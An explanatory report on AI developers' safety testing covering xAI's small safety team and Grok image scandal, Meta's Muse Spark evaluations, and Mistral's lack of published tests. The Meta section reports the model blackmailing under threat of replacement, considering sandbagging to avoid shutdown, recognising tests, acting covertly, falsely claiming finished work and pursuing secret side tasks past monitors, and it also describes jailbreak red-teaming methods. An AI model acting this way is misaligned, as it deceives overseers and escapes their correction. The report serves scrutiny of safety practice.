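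LatchBio added that the version then deployed was a significant improvement on the versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested earlier. It gave no scores for those earlier versions and did not say whether any had been released publicly. If one had, users had a less protected model for a time, and the August card may not describe its replacement.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, which has a new and larger base model, on September 21. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes an entirely new set of safeguards and calls the model the strongest the company had tested at refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. Its two safety figures are that 3.3% of risky requests got through on a new version of HackerBench and that the model scored 62.4% on LatchBio's biosafety benchmark, where Grok 4.6 had averaged 62.1%. The announcement includes no virology score or MASK result and doesn't mention a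 card. It says security companies can use the model's attack skills for defence research by invitation only, which is similar to how Anthropic and OpenAI handle their strongest hacking models.

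## xAI: the people who do the testing

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people.

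### How good the number is

This is the best staffing evidence for any developer outside the leading three, but it rests on two unnamed people. They were among more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and Musk's social network X, and others, who spoke to the Post. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing the company, later gave a similar figure under his own name. He told the New York City Council in October 2026 that three of the company's 200 technical employees (1.5%) had worked on AI safety training during his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kim left in September 2025, so the two accounts cover much of the same period. He could be one of the Post's unnamed sources, so the accounts may not be independent. He also has a stake in how xAI's safety work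 looks.

Both figures are also narrow. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or behave well, overlaps with testing but is a different job. Some of the work also happened elsewhere in the company. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a small group of senior leaders who shared responsibility for product safety and the model's behaviour. In his legal complaint, Kim says he worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the "MechaHitler" episode of July 2025, according to Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026). So "two or three" is probably accurate for the dedicated team but too low for everyone who ever tested Grok for something harmful.

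xAI had a chance to give its own number. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the winter 2025 index, which asked each company to describe its technical safety teams and estimate their size. The published answers to that question include none from xAI. A blank is weak evidence of a small team, because the leading labs gave no numbers either.

The team's output is consistent with the low figure. Norman Mu, who led the team, listed its milestones in a farewell post on X: xAI's first official risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. Between August and November 2025 the company published a framework and cards for four models. Three people could do that in a year if they relied mainly on public benchmarks, as xAI did, but they could hardly also have written unpublished biology tests, recruited experts for weeks of red-teaming and run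 an uplift trial.

Money was probably not the obstacle to hiring safety testers at xAI. The company's human data team oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs to improve them. Virologists and vulnerability researchers are harder to find, but a company that can hire hundreds of tutors can usually hire ten such specialists if its leaders want them.

### The departures

Siddiqui and colleagues reported that three of the senior employees responsible for preventing widespread harm announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. The roles match those of Mu; Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. If Mu was one of the two or three people in the Post's count, his departure alone reduced the team by a third or a half. The team had just lost its leader and may have had nobody free to proofread the framework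 that xAI issued on December 30, which contains a stray footnote.

Cofounder Jimmy Ba announced his exit on February 10, 2026. He had led both research and safety, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), so the same person had been in charge of making Grok more capable and deciding how carefully to check it. With Ba gone, six of the 12 founders had left, and at least six other researchers had announced their departures within a few weeks. xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's questions.

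Former staff then told The Verge that safety was one reason they had become disillusioned. Field's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* cites a source who said many people disliked the company's focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety. One former employee called safety "a dead org at xAI", and another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Tangermann repeats both quotes in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. The second employee added that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Musk, however, said that some people had left in a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

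"Zero safety" can't be literally true of the whole company, because xAI published the Grok 4.20 card within two months of those interviews, and someone had to run its automated alignment audit and read the transcripts. The former employees may have been describing how little influence safety staff had over the product, or a real gap between one team leaving and another replacing it. Both had left by then and could not have known who the replacements were.

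### Whether safety can be everyone's job

Musk also answered the criticism on X, writing that "everyone's job is safety". He cited Tesla and SpaceX, saying neither has a massive, independent safety department, according to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

This argument has some merit. A separate safety team often has to persuade other people to fix the problems it finds, while an engineer who trains the model can fix them directly. Employees may also stop worrying about safety once a department is responsible for it. And ordinary engineers are well suited to running some tests. SpaceXAI's test of AI research ability, for example, needed the kind of people the company already employed.

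The argument fails for most dangerous-capability evaluations, which depend on expertise outside machine learning, such as virology and vulnerability research. Even 200 machine-learning engineers can't do a virologist's part of this work, however conscientious they are.

Cars and rockets are also a poor comparison because a model's dangerous failures are harder to notice. When a rocket explodes, everyone who worked on it finds out the same day. But a model that gives excellent advice to someone planning an attack looks to its engineers like it is working well. They will learn otherwise only if someone checks, and a busy product team can easily put that off.

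SpaceX's own safety record is also disputed. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries there, including one death, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its workers extensively. Workplace injuries are weak evidence of whether a rocket is safe to fly, but they do count against the idea that shared responsibility for safety is enough.

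Shared responsibility also means that no one person is responsible for receiving warnings. In 2025, safety staff at X had concerns about Grok but struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact.

### The image scandal

In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person. Users had Grok put women into sexual poses or replace their clothes with bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images from December 29 to January 8, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that xAI immediately fixes any bug that lets one through. His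 denial covered only nudity, so it doesn't strictly contradict the estimate of sexualised images.

xAI did not need more testers to discover this problem. Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in messages, that the tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of the people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. One person who worked with Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. By the time of the December launch, the fault had been on public display for half a year.

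More people would still have helped. X mostly found child sexual abuse material by matching images against a database of known ones, and a newly edited picture matches nothing in the database. A company needs engineers to train a detector for new images and reviewers to check what it flags. A larger team could also have replaced one worker's estimate of 90% with a proper measurement before launch, then repeated the measurement after each fix to see whether it had worked.

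But a measurement would not have settled whether to launch. Former employees said xAI had deliberately chosen to allow more sexual material. The company had once advised staff to skip such content when reviewing, so that Grok would not learn to make it, but by the summer of 2025 it had dropped that advice for at least some of them. In meetings, Musk repeatedly promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. A tester who reported a 90% compliance rate in November would have been asking the leadership to hold back a feature that served its main goal.

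Within weeks of the outcry, the company restricted image generation to paying accounts, and X announced that it would block edits that put real people into revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal. These changes restricted who could use the tool and for what, so the company could have made them in December without hiring anyone. This also suggests that nobody handling the warnings had the power to act on them. Even a safety team of 30 would have needed someone able to delay the launch.

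That conclusion doesn't fully apply to biology or hacking. Any user could see that Grok would undress people in images, but very few can tell whether its advice on growing a virus is right. A company with too few specialists could miss such dangers, and then nobody would be able to warn management.

### Devin Kim's allegations

Kim's case is also mainly about authority. He joined xAI in 2024 and moved into a senior role within months. In June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. In the lawsuit, he says he complained repeatedly that xAI's failure to prioritise safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He also says that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safety mechanisms he asked for, then abruptly fired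 him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety.

Kim says in the lawsuit that Musk expected appropriate safety testing and that Ba flouted his instructions. The Verge's second source blamed Musk. Either account could be right, and both could be partly right if Musk endorsed testing in general but disliked its results. In both accounts, the obstacle was someone senior enough to overrule the people raising concerns.

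In his testimony on October 16, 2026, Kim said he had built systems used to train Grok and had warned that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons, as Kang reported in *xAI Safety* (2026). He said his boss told him that working on AI safety was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. He also said the company had pressured him to bypass safety features.

All of this is Kim's side of a lawsuit seeking damages. Since June 2026, Kim has also been president of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit of Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who had defended the company's testing of Grok 4. Kim's account doesn't contradict Hendrycks's, because xAI could have run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4 while its managers resisted acting on the results.

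The company has said little in reply. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lawsuit. The council had to subpoena the company to get it to testify, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear, according to Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI*. The company missed the hearing on October 5 and sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of global government affairs, to the next one. She said under oath that she knew nothing of Kim's firing or his allegations. Julie Menin, the council's Speaker, told reporters she believed this was a lie. Alternatively, the company may have chosen a witness who really didn't know, which would have spared it from confirming or denying the figure of three in 200.

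### Under SpaceX

xAI began recruiting for its safety team after the image scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues found advertisements for several safety roles and for a manager to handle requests from law enforcement. One technical post involved building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. The company plainly needed such people, but they would not be the ones to test whether Grok can help with a pathogen. The broader hacking and biology tests of mid-2026 suggest that SpaceXAI either hired some specialists too or borrowed more of their work.

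A safety team of some kind still existed in October 2026. At the hearing, Menin, the council's Speaker, said she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how that fitted with the company's "strict controls". Castillo Madrid answered that her safety team could look into that instance, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). Nine months after the scandal, the company's staff had still not stopped the same kind of failure.

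Musk had announced another name change that month, from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). The group then laid off around 60 people in November who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Only a few employees stayed to keep the tool running, and it remained open to users, the Chinese news outlet 界面 reported in *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026).

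Those 60 people built a product, and there is no sign that the company cut its dedicated safety staff at the same time. But if safety is everyone's job, as Musk says, then most of the people responsible for the safety of Grok's image generator have now gone.

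## Meta: from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with a model card, which xAI failed to do for Grok 4 three months later. The card named three critical risks: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, child safety, and help with cyberattacks. It gave almost no results, and no scores for its tests on hacking or on chemical and biological weapons. Meta wrote that the hacking tests had shown no plausible route to a catastrophe. It said that experts had designed the chemical and biological tests, but did not report what those tests had found.

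The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index covered seven companies and credited only the three leading labs with reporting substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. It did not count what Meta reported in its model card as substantive testing.

Some of the missing numbers appeared a year later in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, which compares Muse Spark with Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick scored 26.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, slightly above the 22% human baseline in xAI's cards. On WMDP's biology questions it scored 85.9%, less than three points behind Muse Spark. These scores don't show that Llama 4 was dangerous, and Meta may have had better testing methods by 2026. But anyone could download Llama 4's weights and keep them, so Meta had to find any problems before release. Outsiders could not tell how thoroughly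 it had tested for them.

### Where the testers came from

Meta's current testing team formed after a reorganisation. On June 30, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg put the company's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, Fortune (2025) reported. Wang had been chief executive of Scale AI, a data-labelling company that also tests models.

Several safety staff also moved from Scale AI to Meta. Summer Yue, who had set up Scale AI's safety and evaluation lab and served as Alexandr Wang's AI chief of staff, joined Meta as a director in July 2025, according to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*. Zifan Wang, another former head of that lab, has worked on red-teaming at Meta since September 2025, according to The Org's *Zifan Wang*. Yue is the contact for the April 2026 report, and Nathaniel Li, first author of the paper that introduced WMDP, is the contact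 for the July report.

In June 2026, Meta also hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the security startup Virtue AI, along with some of their staff, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue AI made tools for automated red-teaming and for blocking harmful behaviour while a model runs.

The size of the team is not public. Meta credits its safety reports to a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and an AI security team, and names no individuals except the contacts. The April report runs to more than 150 pages and covers dozens of tests, many of which Meta built or commissioned. A team of two or three people, like xAI's safety team in 2025, could not have produced it even with the outside help Meta had, but there is no basis for a more precise estimate.

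Reports that Meta was cutting its risk staff in 2025 concern a different part of the company. NPR reported in May that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and in October Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. The affected reviewers assessed whether a new feature might invade people's privacy or harm teenagers. They did not test whether a model could help someone grow a virus, so the cuts are weak evidence about frontier-model testing. Product review and model testing both involve the content rules for Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Meta tested the chatbot against those rules but chose not to publish the numbers.

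### The release process

Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, launched inside Meta AI on April 8, 2026. The launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark*, had a short section on safety, and the full report followed 20 days later. On launch day, Meta also replaced its safety framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new framework adds loss of control to the risks it covers and applies to both open-weight and closed models.

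Under the framework, Meta asks whether a model could substantially contribute to any listed threat scenario, such as a small group of people with low or moderate skills succeeding at complex biological work. If it could, Meta rates the model "high risk" and must add safeguards until the remaining risk is "moderate or lower". Unlike xAI's two limits, this rating starts from the model's capabilities.

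Meta tested Muse Spark at intervals during training and again before launch. After a preliminary assessment, it also gave early versions to a small percentage of users before the general release, with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on.

The key decision-makers on the risk ratings were Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk. The report does not name the director, who is probably Yue. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff also took part in the review. Wang was in charge of building the model and helped decide whether it was safe to release, much as Jimmy Ba led both research and safety at xAI. Someone that senior can stop a launch but also has a strong interest in going ahead.

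### Biology and chemistry

Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The model scored 49.7% on the virology test, about the same as GPT-5.4's 49.5%, but Meta pointed out that it is hard to say what score would mean a model could help an attacker in the real world.

The company therefore built more direct tests with Faculty, a British AI firm, and outside specialists. They wrote 44 tasks about the steps at which an attack would otherwise fail: 15 on chemical agents, 16 on biological agents and 13 on operations such as planning and avoiding detection. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. A model that averaged half the available points was rated possibly enabling, and one that averaged 70% was rated likely enabling.

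Meta ran these tasks on an isolated computing cluster, using a helpful-only model. Even that version refused some of them, because traces of safety training remained, so the testers also used a jailbreak. Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of the chemical tasks, 8 of the biological ones and 12 of the operational ones. (Meta's text gives the biological result as 53%, which is impossible with 16 tasks.)

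xAI's cards contain nothing this close to a real attack, but the marking is open to question. An unnamed open-weight model graded every answer, including its own. Experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, so Meta left such mistakes out of the published scores. Muse Spark also had no tools or internet access, and Meta accordingly treats the results as a lower bound. A separate group of consultants read some of the answers and agreed that the model could make an attack easier.

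The open-weight model that did the grading performed about as well as Muse Spark, with 8, 9 and 12 tasks. Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk. It could have argued, as xAI did about hacking, that its model added little to what attackers already had, and its case would have been stronger than xAI's because its comparison was with an open-weight model.

The release then depended on the safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of 501 hazardous biology prompts, Meta AI refused 98%, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75% for GPT-5.4. The comparison favours Meta because it tested its own finished product but accessed rival models through developer interfaces, without the extra protections of their consumer apps.

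The attacks Meta used to test its biology and chemistry refusals were also fairly weak. They followed five fixed templates, such as hiding the request in a poem. For general harmful requests, Meta used a much stronger method, in which another model held a conversation with the target and changed tactics after each failure. By the end of these attacks, 52% of the forbidden requests had succeeded against Meta AI's reasoning mode, down from 63% before Meta improved its instructions. Meta said it planned to look into adaptive attacks for biology and chemistry too. It has other protections, including long-term monitoring of users, but keeps the details secret. The public evidence that the remaining risk was moderate therefore comes mostly from attacks weaker than the method Meta had already built.

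### Hacking

Meta rated the hacking risk moderate because Muse Spark was clearly weaker than its rivals, and Meta took care to show that the weakness was real. On Cybench, it gave the model up to 30 attempts at each of the 40 challenges, with up to 24 hours and 100 answers per attempt. The model solved 65.4% on a single attempt and 82.2% with 30, while Opus 4.6 had scored 93% and 100%. Meta also reviewed every success for cheating. In two challenges the model had found published solutions online, and Meta marked those attempts as failures.

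Muse Spark scored 43.5% on CyberGym, while Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% in Anthropic's own test. The software around a model, which gives it tools and manages its memory, can cause such a gap. Meta therefore ran Opus 4.6 in the software it had used for Muse Spark, and Opus scored 72.2%, which largely rules out that software as the cause. The transcripts suggested a difference in method. Opus compiled the vulnerable program and added debugging code to see why an attack failed, whereas Muse Spark mostly read the source code and guessed again.

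Irregular tested the model independently with its own private challenges. Given 20 runs at each, Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 challenges that tested a single skill, but none of the 10 that required a complete attack across several machines. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* agrees with Meta's rating and adds that the model did worse when it had to plan across parts of a network or use findings from one phase in the next.

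### Loss of control

To assess loss of control, Meta asked whether the model could defeat either testing before release or automated monitoring afterwards. Testing could fail if AI research sped up so much that evaluators fell behind, so Meta measured the model's research ability. It published reference levels for some of the results, but crossing one does not automatically change the rating.

One of these tests uses 30 machine-learning competitions. Muse Spark won medals in 15.8% of them, against a reference level of 60%. This result deserves less confidence than the hacking scores. Technical problems limited Meta to four of the ten planned runs of the full set. The model also stopped after about four hours on average, although it had 24. Meta took this as a sign of limited ability, but better prompting might have kept the model working. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research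 papers, Meta ran each task ten times. Muse Spark beat the best published human result on five tasks, the same number as each of the three rival models.

To test monitoring, Meta told the model to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a second one. It managed both in 36.2% of runs with no monitor and in 8.8% when another model monitored its actions and answers. When the monitor could also read its reasoning, the figure fell below 2%.

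The results on the model's tendencies were worse. The Agentic Misalignment test puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email and either threatens it with replacement or gives it a goal that conflicts with the company's. The model can protect itself or its goal only through harmful actions, such as blackmail. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 never did. Meta replied that the test does not allow an ethical way to achieve the goal and that Meta AI did not use the model as an autonomous agent. The second point was a fair reason to release a chatbot in April, but it would not apply to a version that developers could use to build agents.

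Meta also tested for sandbagging by telling Muse Spark that earlier versions had been terminated for showing dangerous expertise, and that it would be shut down if it did the same. Under this pressure the model considered hiding its ability in 15.2% of cases, up from 2.2% under mild pressure, but its scores on chemistry and biology fell by only 3.6 percentage points.

### When the model recognises a test

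All these results assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the company's assessments, reports that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising a test as a test) that Apollo had seen. Muse Spark often identified Apollo's scenarios as alignment tests, sometimes named Apollo, and reasoned that it should therefore behave well.

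In May, Apollo Research (2026) noted that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also speculated about being in a test, and warned that more capable models would probably hide such thoughts better. Meta could not compare its model's rate of such speculation with that of its rivals' models because it had no access to their full reasoning.

Meta investigated by having another model read Muse Spark's reasoning on Meta's own set of alignment tests. The reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.6% of cases on public benchmarks, but in only 1.0% on unpublished ones. (The report's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%.) Muse Spark's training data may have included material about the public tests, or the private ones may be more realistic. Either way, a developer that can write its own tests gets better evidence than one that has to rely on public ones.

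Meta then compared the answers in which the model had voiced suspicion with the rest. It found a significant difference in three of 20 evaluations, and in all three the model did better when it was suspicious. One of the three used questions that the model should have declined because they had no good answer. It correctly declined 82% of the time when it was suspicious and 57% of the time when it wasn't. Suspicion was uncommon on that test, so removing the suspicious answers would lower the overall score by only two or three points.

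Meta concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had a limited effect, but several of the comparisons had little chance of detecting one. The model voiced suspicion only three times on the flattery test. On a deception test, it voiced suspicion in more than a third of cases, but it rarely deceived anyone whether it was suspicious or not.

This problem probably doesn't undermine the high-risk rating for biology and chemistry. The model's responses on those tests seldom showed suspicion, and if it had hidden some of its ability, the true risk would be higher than the rating implies. The reassuring results on behaviour are less reliable. Apollo found that Muse Spark acted covertly in 8% of cases on average, and in up to 30% on an impossible coding task, where it falsely claimed to have finished. Apollo told Meta that the model often gave recognising a test as its reason for being honest,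 so those rates could be higher in real use.

### The outside evaluators

Meta used many outside organisations for Muse Spark. Some ran tests themselves, while others wrote tests or advised Meta's staff:

| Organisation | Work on Muse Spark |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tested for sabotage, covert action, sandbagging and evaluation awareness |
| Irregular | Ran its own private hacking challenges |
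| Scale AI | Ran FORTRESS, a test of resistance to seriously harmful requests |
| HandshakeAI | Supplied people to attack the chatbot's safeguards |
| Gray Swan | Tested resistance to hostile instructions hidden in other material |
| Charlemagne Labs | Analysed the economics of scams and built a test of social engineering |
| SecureBio | Wrote biology and refusal tests, and advised |
| Faculty | Helped build the attack-step tasks and a test of biological design tools |
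| Deloitte and Frontier Design | Advised on biological threats and on interpreting results |

Meta also used PropensityBench, which researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI built to test models in high-stakes scenarios, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*.

HandshakeAI's work shows the value of having staff who can act on findings. Its testers spent about 149 hours on the exercise and made 58 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot's reasoning mode, nine of which succeeded. After Meta made changes, they retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and only two still worked. But the testers prioritized self-harm and sexual, violent and other crimes, so the exercise was no substitute for having biologists attack the safeguards against weapons.

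Scale AI is not independent of Meta in any ordinary sense, and an auditor with similar ties to a client would normally have to turn down the job. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) described Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI as an acquisition, though Meta formally bought a 49% stake without voting rights. Scale AI's former chief executive now helps decide Meta's risk ratings, and two former heads of Scale AI's safety lab work on Meta's safety team.

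In April, though, Scale AI gave Muse Spark a worse risk score on FORTRESS (20.3) than Opus 4.6 (13.0) or GPT-5.4 Pro (14.8). The reasoning mode of Meta AI did even worse, at 24.0. Meta's stake in Scale AI matters more for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, which in July had the best score of the models compared, at 12.3. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) presents third-party red-teaming as confirmation that the model resists jailbreaks, but favorable results from a company partly owned by Meta are weak confirmation. The hacking and deception results are more credible, since they come from Irregular and Apollo.

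### The reports since April

The next version, Muse Spark Contemplating, has several copies of the model work on a problem together and reason for longer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 3, 2026) covers only some of the April tests. Muse Spark Contemplating scored slightly higher on the virology test (51.9%) but refused slightly less often on BioTIER (95.4%).

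Meta did not retest Contemplating on hacking tasks and assumed it would do as well as Muse Spark. Its main reason, a good one, was that users could reach this mode only through a chat window, without the tools an attacker would need. Meta also judged that the group would be no better at attacks than the original model given the same amount of computation. That may be right, but Meta could have tested it, as Google DeepMind did with Deep Think.

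Muse Spark 1.1 followed on July 9, and this time developers could connect the model to their own tools and build agents with it. Meta assessed it for that riskier use and tested hacking again:

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, one attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
| CyberGym, one attempt | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| Irregular's complete attacks | 0% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
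| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Harmful acts, Agentic Misalignment | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 11.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Meta could no longer rule out a high hacking risk before safeguards, so it added protections against misuse and again rated the remaining risk moderate. This was cautious, since the model still failed nearly all the complete attacks. It also shows how quickly a rating can go out of date, because three months earlier Meta had described a substantial gap between the model's abilities and the high level. The rating for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known agents, stayed high before safeguards. In April, Meta had postponed a full assessment of help with new biological weapons until a future deployment called for one.

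The fall in harmful acts from 47.7% to 1.1% was especially important because the model was just becoming available for building agents. Meta may well have trained the behaviour out. But the model may also have recognised the test, since Agentic Misalignment is public and Meta's own research had shown that Muse Spark was much more likely to recognise public tests. The new report also includes an automated alignment audit, which the April report lacked.

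Meta's April report gives the original Muse Spark a jailbreak success rate of 44.6% on the company's main test, while the July report gives 25.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also fell, from 81.7% to 51.0%, so Meta probably changed the test. Muse Spark 1.1's rate of 0.5% is still a large improvement on 25.2%, but it probably isn't comparable with the April figure.

In September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without its most intensive reasoning mode, which it said would follow after additional safety testing (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). This is the clearest public sign that testing at Meta can delay a product, if only briefly and for one feature.

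Meta then returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, which it announced on October 15 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026), Meta said the model was less capable than Muse Wonder, which it had released three days earlier.

The earlier risk ratings can't simply carry over to Muse Spark Open. In April and June, Meta left out tests in which an attacker retrains the model, on the grounds that users could not get the weights. Users can get the weights of this model, so they can train away its refusals and run it on their own computers, without Meta's monitoring and filters. Meta's framework applies to open models too, so Muse Spark Open has to qualify as moderate risk without most of the protections behind the earlier models'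 rating. A retraining test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would provide the relevant evidence.

### Tests that are still missing

Meta came closest to testing manipulation with Charlemagne Labs' work on scams. In 852 scenarios, Muse Spark tried to persuade a simulated victim to do something such as install software, and another model judged how convincing it was. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly above the best of four open-weight models. The test is useful for judging fraud, but it did not involve human participants or measure whether a model can shift political or other beliefs, which is an odd gap for a company that offers its chatbot to billions of people. Google DeepMind measured changes in belief in a study with human participants.

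Meta has published no uplift trial either. It bases its claim that Muse Spark might help an attacker on marking schemes and consultants' opinions. A trial would probably not change the rating, which is already high, but it could show how much the safeguards reduce the help a determined person gets. The refusal rates do not measure this reduction.

No outside body has audited the whole programme. Apollo and Irregular checked parts of it with their own tests, and Irregular publicly agreed with the hacking rating. But no outsider has repeated Meta's attack-step tasks, inspected its undisclosed safeguards or confirmed that those safeguards reduce chemical and biological risk to moderate, a judgement every release since April has depended on.

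## Mistral: no published dangerous-capability tests under a European code that requires evaluations

The French company Mistral is Europe's leading AI developer. It signed the EU's code of practice for AI models but published no test of whether its flagship model, Mistral Large 3, could help with weapons, hacking or AI research. Meta, which declined to sign the code, published more than 150 pages of test results for Muse Spark alone.

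### What Mistral has published

The Future of Life Institute looked for tests of Mistral Large 3 in five areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI research, scheming and manipulation) and found none. It also found no account of elicitation, no uplift trial, no external testing before release and no rewards for outsiders who report unsafe behaviour. Mistral has no public safety framework, although it promised to publish one by signing the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The company did not answer the Institute's survey, and the index lists no safety team there.

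Mistral's next flagship, Medium 3.5, came out on April 29, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* (2026). Mistral's model card covers coding and reasoning benchmarks, instructions for running the model, and the licence. Its only mention of safety is a setting in a sample configuration file for the company's coding tool. Mistral's documentation page for the older Medium 3 is a product sheet with ratings for speed and performance.

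Mistral has people who can measure hacking ability. When it launched a preview of its largest model, Large 4, on October 6, 2026, it called the model state of the art among open models for cybersecurity. The launch post opened with an interactive feature named "ctf-speedrun", apparently after the capture-the-flag exercises that other developers use as safety tests. Mistral released the weights later that month under the slogan "Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders".

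A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. If Large 4 is the best open model for finding flaws, its release gave attackers a better tool than any they could download before, and Mistral can't defend the release by pointing to an equally capable open model.

The company also has some safety engineers. In August 2026 it released a small open-weight model that detects unsafe text and images. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that this classifier beats models up to seven times its size. Building it involved defining the unsafe categories, training the classifier and measuring its errors, which is useful work but doesn't require biologists.

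### What outside tests found

Outsiders have mostly tested what Mistral's models refuse to do. The Future of Life Institute collected results for Large 3 and seven models from other developers in May 2026:

| Test | What the score means | Mistral Large 3 | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Harmful requests refused | 40% | 77–94% |
| HarmBench | Resistance to jailbreaks (1 is best) | 0.47 | 0.68–0.99 |
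| MASK | Lies under pressure | 58.6% | 9.9–53.8% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, hazardous questions | Questions not refused | 100% | 42.3–100% |
| TrustLLM, truthfulness | Accuracy and honesty (1 is best) | 0.51 | 0.40–0.52 |

The clearest result comes from AIR-Bench, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Mistral Large 3 refused about half as many prompts as the next-worst model. It refused only 21% of prompts in the group of categories that includes cybersecurity.

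Mistral's model is less unusual on hazardous virology questions. It refused none, but DeepSeek's also refused none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 0.5%. (The Institute calls the figure a refusal rate but counts lower scores as better, so 100% presumably means the model answered everything.) The refusal test doesn't show whether the answers were any good.

Large 3 came last on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University, but its average of 0.67 is probably misleading. One test, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes and accepts only an exact match with the expected answer. Large 3 scored 0.14 on it, well below the one in three expected from random guessing, so it may often have answered in the wrong format. Gemini scored zero on BBQ, yet its published average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four scores. If BBQ were left out for every model, Large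 3 would score about 0.8 and finish slightly ahead of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

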